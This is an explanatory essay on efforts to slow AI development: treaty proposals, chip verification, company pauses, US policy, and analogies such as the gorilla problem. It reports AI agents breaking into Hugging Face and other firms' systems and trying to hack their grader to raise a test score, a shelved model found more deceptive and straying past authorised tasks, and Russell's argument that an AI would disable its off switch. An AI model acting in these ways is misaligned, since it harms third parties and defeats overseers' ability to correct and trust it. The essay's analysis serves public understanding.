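Plan A is meant to make research visible by requiring companies to publish it. A critic in the discussion of its announcement objected that publication could spread an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on a modest computer. The critic wanted to restrict such knowledge to vetted researchers, with Chinese officials stationed in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then have the algorithm and either could run it in secret. The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that limits on what researchers may say would make it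 harder for the public to judge the risks.

Openness lets outsiders notice a dangerous line of work early and demand a ban on it, but nobody can withdraw an algorithm after publishing it. Plan A would therefore have to stop dangerous research before it produced results, which is nearly as hard as enforcing MIRI's ban.

### Could a hidden project win?

The AI Futures Project thinks investigators could locate about 98.5% of existing chips. According to Alexander, it estimates that a country using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach runaway AI progress.

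Smuggling gives some reason to doubt that so few chips would escape. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. A cooperative Chinese government could find and declare many of these chips, but a dishonest one would already have a supply of chips with false sales records. If 1% of the 660,000 stayed hidden, those chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under two days. Reaching the limit would not in itself be a disaster, because Scher and colleagues set it below the level they consider dangerous with current algorithms.

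Plan A is designed so that a hidden project falls behind. If declared compute doubled every year and the hidden stock stayed the same, a 1.5% share would shrink to about 0.05% in five years, and old chips would also wear out. Yet Scher and colleagues warn that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share. A smaller share makes a cheat less likely to overtake everyone else, but a misaligned superintelligence built on those chips could still escape. The hidden chips also become more useful as algorithms improve, and under Plan A the cheat could read the published research.

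The possibility of some cheating is a weak reason to refuse a deal, because without one China could openly use all of its chips for the project it would otherwise run in secret. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog fairly described the temptation to cheat, arguing that China would gain by signing the deal and breaking it even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow America down.

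### Inspection and power

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that governments would not have to monitor every personal computer, as some critics fear they would, because ordinary devices are too weak to matter. The largest successful training run on scattered chips reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. By Plan A's estimate, a frontier model would need 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers working together, which a government could hardly organise in secret.

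Monitoring inside the data centres is a more serious worry. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A gives governments physical access to the unencrypted text of AI conversations, in a future where almost all business and politics runs through AI. The plan sets aside some compute for services that keep no record of what users type, but caps it at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, compared with up to 100 billion without that protection. The scenario's authors replied that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share. They also argued that surveillance would be worse without a deal, because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI.

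The MIRI draft could work with less intrusive monitoring, at least at first. If existing models are safe to run, inspectors mainly need to know that nobody is training a new one, and they can often check this without reading anyone's conversations. Once a model can do dangerous research, inspectors also need to know what people are asking it to do. An early halt would therefore protect privacy better than a late one. Plan A's expert-level AIs would need close monitoring for as long as they ran.

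Whoever enforces the agreement could also abuse it. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project denies that the plan would create a central planner for the world's AI. But a commenter on the critical essay argued that every such plan has a close variant with the same controls and fewer protections for the public, and that the governments in charge would prefer that variant. The commenter thought only Plan S avoids this problem.

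Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse their treaty, but they think the present course is worse. They expect that between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence built by a private company. That is a strong argument for some kind of public control, but a weaker one for the particular institutions in either proposal, since both let two governments decide what everyone else may build. Plan A's best protection against misuse is that outsiders could see how companies train their models. The MIRI treaty's best protection is that there would be no superintelligence to seize while the ban held.

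### Who decides what the evidence means?

Suppose an audit finds that 2,000 chips are missing. They might be broken, miscounted or running in a secret laboratory, and an official has to decide which. Officials who have spent years defending the agreement have a reason to conclude that the chips are broken or miscounted, and those who always opposed it have a reason to conclude that they are in a secret laboratory.

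The critical essay compares this with nuclear deterrence. Radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air, but the warning that AI is getting out of control might be a disputed judgment by a panel of experts. In one example from the scenario, a Chinese company in 2031 finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine and American ones want to ban it, so the two presidents shout and bargain until China gives in. The essay argues that a deal should include rules for settling such disputes, especially when each side can destroy the other's data centres. The scenario's authors replied that they would welcome a better procedure, but that even this loose arrangement is better than none.

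The MIRI draft sets out more procedure. A country accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The technical body must give the United States and China everything it learns, so that their intelligence agencies can reach their own conclusions. This makes it harder for one set of officials to hide a problem, but it cannot make either government act. Gan's finding that cooperation depends on a timely response applies here too, because a country that is cheating can get further ahead while governments argue about missing chips.

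### Who would sign?

Neither group claims that governments are ready for its proposal. Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not yet exist. Plan A gives a 5% to 20% chance that it or something like it will happen. When Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo whether the world would solve alignment in time, Kokotajlo said that, all things considered, he thought it would not.

In the scenario, China signs because it is losing the race. The critical essay questions whether China will see itself as losing. America's lead in AI models is small, and China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else. The reply to the essay was that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal. That is probably true, but it also means the country ahead has less reason to want one, and both countries have to agree.

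Both groups have therefore considered smaller steps. Scher and colleagues sketch a path that starts with a joint declaration and an agreement not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he partly regrets writing a scenario in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

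One rule he suggests would require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. It would spread the delay over the whole takeoff, as the more successful national policies in Gan's model did.

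## What have attempts to slow AI achieved so far?

No government has adopted the MIRI treaty, Plan A or a limit on how much compute companies may use for research. People have tried less ambitious ways of slowing AI since 2023. The simplest test of these is whether they delayed anything, and for how long.

When a company delays the release of a finished model, it limits misuse and may slow rivals who would have trained on the model's answers. But the company's own researchers can still use the model to build the next one. Slowing recursive self-improvement requires delaying development, which means training a more capable model later than planned.

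| Attempt | Delay to release | Delay to development |
|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for a six-month pause, March 2023 | None | None |
| Statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, October 2025 | None | None |
| US export-control order, June 2026 | 19 days, for two Anthropic models | None known |
| OpenAI's reaction to the Hugging Face breach, by July 2026 | None known | Training paused for a time |
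| Letter from AI company employees, July 2026 | None | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None | None |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | About a month, until a later model came out | None known |
| Anthropic's measures, November 2026 | General release of new frontier models paused | At least six weeks, for one model |
| Three bills in Congress, December 2026 | None yet | None yet |

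### Letters and statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The leading companies did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company in July.

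The institute's October 2025 statement made a larger demand, a ban on superintelligence with no fixed end. No country has enacted one.

In July 2026, a request came from inside the AI industry. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the first signatories of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. The letter later had 1,386 signatories. They asked for less than the 2023 signers had. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

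That request is useful because verification technology may take a year or two to develop, and a government that waits until it wants a pause to start the work will not have the means to check one. Companies could also learn something about their rivals from the letter. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. In a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if the others will, this knowledge can persuade each side to hold back. But employees do not set company policy, and the signatories have not yet got the international effort they asked for.

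### Delays that companies chose

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, apparently without ever having invoked them. Such a promise is hard to keep because the company must pause regardless of what its rivals do with the extra time.

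A conditional promise to slow down is easier to make than an unconditional one. Lawfare quotes a market-leading AI company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. But every company can make this promise sincerely and then wait for another to slow down first.

The first reported pause in development followed an accident in which OpenAI's agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a company can stop training at short notice if its leaders are alarmed enough. Altman also said the world might have to pace AI development so that society could adapt to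 new capabilities.

Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer for a new model. There is no sign that OpenAI's research stopped, but the decision shows that a bad result in an alignment test can stop a company from releasing a valuable product.

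On 30 November, Anthropic announced the most substantial delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described several changes at the company, two of which press reports sometimes conflated. The first is a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic improves its classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with this change. The second is a delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the company's next model. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explained that Anthropic's alignment and security were not yet good enough for the next generation of models. Pretraining would therefore start in January instead of November, or later if Anthropic was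 still not satisfied.

Six weeks is short in absolute terms. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by about 30% in that time. The delay probably loses less progress than that, because the chips can do other work in the meantime and researchers can improve the training methods before the run begins. Amodei considers the delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model, though, the leader could stop for much longer than six weeks without a foreign follower overtaking it.

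Reassigning staff may slow Anthropic more than postponing a training run. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. The postponed run can start in January as planned, but the reassigned staff will not be available to speed up the next one unless Anthropic moves them back.

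The evidence shows that companies and governments can delay releases by weeks, but delays to development are less well established. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's postponement are known mainly from the companies' own accounts, and Anthropic's is still under way. Neither shows that frontier development as a whole has slowed. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

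Delaying releases without slowing development can also widen the gap between what companies have and what the public can see. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Holding back such a model protects customers and strangers from it, but does little to stop it from escaping the company or helping to build something worse.

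### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei published an essay giving two reasons for a slowdown. The first was that AI progress had accelerated sharply since the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had sacrificed themselves for their group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis quickly supported the essay.

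He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen in order:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while checking that they comply.

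Anthropic committed only to the first step. Placing evaluators inside AI companies follows the example of banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. Evaluators inside a company might be able to tell whether it kept a promise to train a model slowly, which they cannot learn from the finished model alone.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had given this access to six people from METR. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask these organisations to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

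Embedded evaluators don't slow AI development by themselves, but they could make a slowdown believable to rivals if the companies let them publish what rivals would need to know. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's report on the pace of its research, which suggests that companies may not allow this.

The other two steps have produced less. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. The hotline may help the two governments learn about an accident sooner, but it does not limit what either country builds.

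In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises his five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
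- The government or licensed testers would examine models, with power to block releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models that reached certain levels of capability could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei suggested that the wait before using a new model for research might last 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself will try a wait of only 14 days. Staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait.

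A wait of this kind delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers keep using the old model. If a new model would make research 20% faster, waiting 14 days sets research back by a sixth of that time, or about 2.3 days, and waiting 60 to 90 days sets it back by 10 to 15 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the 14-day wait sets it back by 7 days and the longer one by 30 to 45. The rule therefore delays research only a little while self-improvement is weak and more as it strengthens, which is what Amodei wants from a speed limit.

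But in Gan's model, a similar rule made the world more dangerous when a foreign rival was racing. Amodei wants to pair the speed limit with tighter export controls on China. By Gan's reasoning, those controls would have to slow the follower enough to offset the leader's lost time, and nobody has shown that they would.

### What governments have done

The US government imposed the clearest forced delay, although the president opposes a slowdown. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after the company launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. The models were available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) also reports that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

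An executive order the same month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had explicitly created no licensing requirement. The Commerce Department's action shows that a government can use existing powers to take a frontier model off the market within days, but not that the same powers can stop a company from training models for its own use, which involves no sale.

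On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies promised four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the other three layers.

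These are sensible ways to catch mistakes, but none of them limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the accord creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

Congress had passed no law to slow AI by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

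Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would mainly require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards pacing development, since it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.

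Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If METR's doubling time held, the time horizon would double five times, a 32-fold increase, before the government could use those measures. A law meant to control recursive self-improvement needs at least some powers that take effect immediately.

### What stopped the companies from slowing together

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a classic example. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warned that fear of an investigation could deter companies from cooperating on safety even when the public would clearly benefit. A joint pause is the hardest kind of cooperation to defend under this law, because its purpose is to hold back a better product.

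On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The companies had not announced any joint slowdown at the time. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing specific limits with one another.

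Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable, but for different kinds of work. A company can postpone its own training run without consulting anyone, as Anthropic did, but agreeing with rivals that all of them will postpone carries much more antitrust risk. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every frontier company to slow down would largely avoid the antitrust risk, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

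The voluntary White House accord also sets no penalty for a company that breaks it, and Anthropic calls its own new measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, as Parekh reports. Anthropic's decision in February shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise made only to itself. Amodei writes that the only way to ensure universal compliance is to put the rules in law.

Commercial pressure was visible on the day of the accord. Basu writes that OpenAI presented a new personal assistant and other products at its developer conference while The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In a leaked prospectus for selling shares, Anthropic described a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would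 delay its own share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day in November when it postponed training its latest model by six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is weak evidence that a short delay need not ruin a company. Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough against encryption had circulated over the weekend, and might have excited investors more than the delay worried them. We also can't infer much from a six-week delay about how investors would react to a year-long one.

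### Complaints from both sides

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's November proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large companies can afford the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but the makers of many small custom models cannot.

That objection would be strong against a law covering every model, but Amodei's framework would apply only near the frontier, where a single training run already costs far more than an auditor. The framework could still protect the leading companies from a newcomer about to join them. Sacks is right to be suspicious of companies that write their own rules, and some people who want regulation agree. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump foolish for thinking that no regulation is needed, but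 does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Other critics think Anthropic has restrained itself far too little. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The main complaint, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. When trading began, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Nolan.

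Amodei defends working at the frontier by arguing that a careful company there starts a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that leading the field also speeds it up. OpenAI made agreements with embedded evaluators two months after Anthropic promised to admit them, which fits his theory fairly well. Rivals' responses to Anthropic's delay fit it less well. When Anthropic announced the delay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass humans, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact, but VandeHei and Allen's account of that day includes no matching delay from either company. Rivals seem more willing to copy safety practices that demand little of them than to delay their own work.

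### What the public wants

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). The poll is better evidence that voters would tolerate a slowdown than that they would demand one, because agreeing that AI is developing too fast is easier than supporting a particular law. People who want slower progress may also be worried about jobs, electricity bills or their children's use of chatbots rather than loss of control.

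Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found that AI did not seem to decide votes in the November 2026 midterm elections, except in some local races and ballot measures. But it also found that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well, while those funded by the industry did poorly.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders have joined calls for a bill addressing public anxieties about AI, after Republicans took little action. Trump would still have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto.

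## Would humans facing superintelligence be like gorillas facing humans?

Laws and treaties might delay superintelligence, but a fatalist expects that whenever it arrives, humans will have as little say over their future as gorillas have over theirs. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who made this comparison, is not a fatalist and uses it to argue for building AI differently.

*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) defines the gorilla problem as the question of whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans. Gorillas now have essentially no future "beyond that which we deign to allow".

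Few people wish gorillas harm, but farmers clear the gorillas' forests to grow food, miners dig there for metals, and hunters kill them for meat. Russell likewise thinks that a machine needs only competence to be dangerous, and that films about machines becoming conscious and hating people miss this point.

Humans can also choose to save gorillas. Mountain gorillas almost went extinct in the 1980s, and conservation has since brought their number up to around 1,000, according to Information Matters. But protected gorillas have no control over what happens to their species. Humans could end up in the same position if machines looked after them well. They would be alive and comfortable but unable to reverse the arrangement if they changed their minds.

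### Ants, Neanderthals and conquered peoples

The writer Sam Harris popularised a comparison with ants in a 2016 TED talk. People don't hate ants and may even step over them on the pavement, but they will destroy an anthill without a second thought to build a house there. Even a modest biological difference can come with an enormous difference in power. Chimpanzees are among humans' closest living relatives, yet they too survive only where people leave them room.

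Neanderthals were more like us than gorillas are. Their brains were about as large as ours, and they disappeared roughly 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their territory. Researchers disagree about how much competition, climate, small populations and interbreeding each contributed. If competition was the main cause, a small advantage could have been enough. A population that grows just 0.1% a year faster than an equally large neighbour will be about 150 times its size after 5,000 years, even if neither group intends to replace the other.

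Comparisons with conquest involve people of equal natural intelligence, some of whom had better weapons. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Steel and gunpowder were part of the reason, but smallpox also killed a large share of the population, and tens of thousands of local people who resented Aztec rule fought on the Spanish side. An AI that wanted power might similarly find human allies, especially among companies or countries competing with one another.

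These comparisons share an inference with four steps:

1. Superintelligence would be much more capable than humans.
2. A much more capable party gains control over what happens to the weaker one.
3. Superintelligence would not care about humans.
4. A party that has control and doesn't care about the weaker one will end up harming it.

Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that human intelligence gives humans power over other species, so people who build something more intelligent than themselves face the problem of keeping power over it forever. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do.

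Someone who is 80% confident of each of the four steps, given the ones before it, should be only 41% confident of the conclusion. Being 95% confident of each step raises that to 81%. Anyone who treats the outcome as settled needs to be nearly certain of every step.

### Is intelligence one thing?

Kevin Kelly rejects the first step of this argument. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. A calculator, for example, is better than any person at arithmetic and worse at everything else.

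In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell replies to Kelly by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning nobody could call humans smarter than chimpanzees. That would not protect the chimpanzees, because a species can lose control of its future to another that is worse than it at some things.

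Russell's reply refutes the claim that "smarter" is meaningless, but it leaves open which abilities give one party power over another. Short-term memory evidently isn't one of them. Science, engineering, planning and persuasion probably are, and an AI could be far ahead of us in some of these and behind in others. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 volume, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer writes that such an uneven system could still be disastrous. It might design and release an organism that killed everyone, even if it understood the world less well than we do overall and couldn't keep itself running for more than a year afterwards.

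Russell himself accepts that a single scale of intelligence doesn't fit AI, and concludes that there will be no single moment when AI overtakes humans. A government that planned to slow development once AI became "smarter than humans" would therefore not know when to act. It would do better to set limits on particular abilities, such as automating AI research.

### Did intelligence put humans in charge?

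For nearly all of the about 300,000 years that humans have existed, gorillas had little to fear from them, although people then had brains much like ours. Individual intelligence therefore can't explain most of the power humans have now. Much of it comes from cooperation in large groups and from knowledge that each generation adds to and passes on.

A clever person without the right knowledge can be helpless. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of malnutrition in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. By analogy, a brilliant AI with no experience of running farms, factories or armies might be much less powerful than people would expect from its test scores.

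But AI systems start with a great deal of human culture, because developers train them on it, and they can also cooperate. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that thousands of agents had worked together for four months before the Hugging Face breach. He pointed out that they were copies of the same model, which makes it easy for one to treat another's success as its own. If culture and cooperation are what made humans powerful, a large group of AIs might become powerful even if none was much smarter than a person.

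As this objection shows, humans have one real advantage over gorillas, because they can write laws, inspect data centres and use weaker AI systems to watch stronger ones. Yampolskiy observes that nobody has ever produced a perfectly safe human either, and that society copes because people are roughly equal in power, so a group can restrain any individual. He expects such restraint to fail against something vastly smarter. It might still work while the gap in intelligence is small, which is a reason not to let the gap grow faster than people can adapt their institutions.

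Greater capability also doesn't always bring control. People have tried for centuries to get rid of rats and have mostly failed, because rats breed quickly and hide well. Humans are more like gorillas than rats in this respect, because they breed slowly, live in large, visible cities and depend on a few crops and power grids.

### Would a machine want to be in charge?

Apes compete for rank because ancestors that did so left more descendants. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Russell quotes, thinks that people who fear AI are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, similarly argues that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless somebody builds it in.

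Russell agrees that machines need not inherit such instincts, but thinks they could still seek survival and resources as a means to other goals. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off, so a sufficiently intelligent one has a reason to disable its off switch even if it doesn't fear death. Money and computing power are also useful for almost any goal. Greater intelligence wouldn't correct the goal, just as making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to certain addresses.

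The Hugging Face breach is a fairly good example of what Russell describes, because OpenAI's agents were only trying to get a better test score and nobody had given them a desire for conquest. It is weaker evidence that AI would try to seize permanent control, since breaking into a few computers to pass a test falls far short of ruling the world.

Russell's argument applies most clearly to a machine that pursues one fixed goal at any cost. Developers train today's models on many kinds of tasks, so a model may instead have several weaker tendencies, some of which might restrain the others. But developers don't know exactly what these tendencies are, so they can't easily rule out a dangerous one. So although Pinker and LeCun have shown that intelligence doesn't automatically include a drive for power, they haven't shown that developers will avoid producing one.

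### What difference does design make?

Gorillas' ancestors had no influence over what humans would want. AI developers choose how their systems are trained and can test the results, so they have at least a chance to influence those systems' goals. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell called the gorilla comparison inexact because gorillas did not consciously design humans.

His own proposal uses this difference. In the TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017), he said that a machine should try to satisfy human preferences while remaining unsure what they are. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the robot simply acts, the expected value is 2. If it lets the owner switch it off, and the owner blocks the action only when it would be harmful, the expected value is 6. The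 robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, which it would not have if it were certain the action was good.

It also depends on the owner's judgment. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, letting the owner decide is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting without asking only if e is below 40%. A person can probably meet that standard when deciding whether to cook the cat for dinner, one of Russell's examples. When a superintelligence proposes something that no human understands, the owner may do no better than a coin toss.

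Conitzer explores this difficulty by imagining that ants had aligned humans with their interests. In one of his scenarios, humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they don't know what to do when the ants start dying. In another, humans enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to be speared. Some humans do work out that a fungus is killing the ants, but the rules allow only actions that ants can recognise, such as leading a sick ant away from its nest, so they can't use an antifungal.

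The least restricted of these humans set up a council to decide what ants would want if ants could understand physics. They accelerate some ants to near the speed of light on the council's advice. Nobody can tell whether the ants would have approved. Conitzer assumes throughout that the humans do whatever the alignment scheme requires. So developers might succeed in making a superintelligence obedient and still have no sensible instructions to give it.

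That conclusion depends on how large the gap would be. If a person with enough time and help could follow a superintelligence's reasoning, people could still take a useful part in its decisions, and ants would be the wrong comparison. Conitzer doubts that human understanding can stretch that far, citing how little intuitive grasp of quantum physics people have gained in a century. But he suggests that humans might find reasonably good solutions to the problem over a long period of reflection, if they can avoid a race to superintelligence.

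### Infants and their parents

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the foundations of modern AI, said at a conference in August 2025 that the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). He wants developers to give AI something like a mother's concern for her child. He argued that an AI with this concern would not want to get rid of it, because it wouldn't want us to die.

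Babies get fed even though they can't force anyone to feed them, so the comparison disproves the idea that a much more capable party must neglect or exploit a weaker one. It is less convincing about control, because a baby can get its mother out of bed but doesn't decide where the family lives. Hinton seems to accept this in his more recent version, quoted by TechCentral.ie, where he recommends AI mothers over AI assistants because you can fire an assistant but "you can’t fire your mother". TechCentral.ie's columnist objects that the metaphor is sexist and treats care as naturally feminine. Replacing "mother" with "parent" would address much of that objection, but humans would still be permanent dependants.

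Parental care evolved over millions of years because animals whose helpless young died of neglect left fewer descendants, yet some human parents still abandon their children. AI developers have no comparable process for producing concern, and may not get many chances to correct a failure. Hinton said he did not know how to produce such concern in AI technically, according to Entrepreneur.

Hinton doesn't draw a fatalistic conclusion from this. In 2025 he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. He has also compared AI to a cute tiger cub, which should worry its owner unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it's grown. This comparison fits reasonably well with the gorilla one, and it allows for delay, since someone who doesn't yet know how to raise a safe tiger can wait before getting one.

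### Would trade protect humans?

A superintelligence that did not care about people might still find them useful. The usual objection is that humans don't trade with ants, but Grace (2023) argues in *We Don't Trade With Ants* that this objection misunderstands why humans don't trade with them.

Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning inside pipes, chasing away crop pests or carrying glue into tiny cracks. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar, and suggests offering them $5 to make the work attractive. A colony can strip about 70 grams a day from an animal carcass, so it could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, where a human cleaner would cost around $35 an hour.

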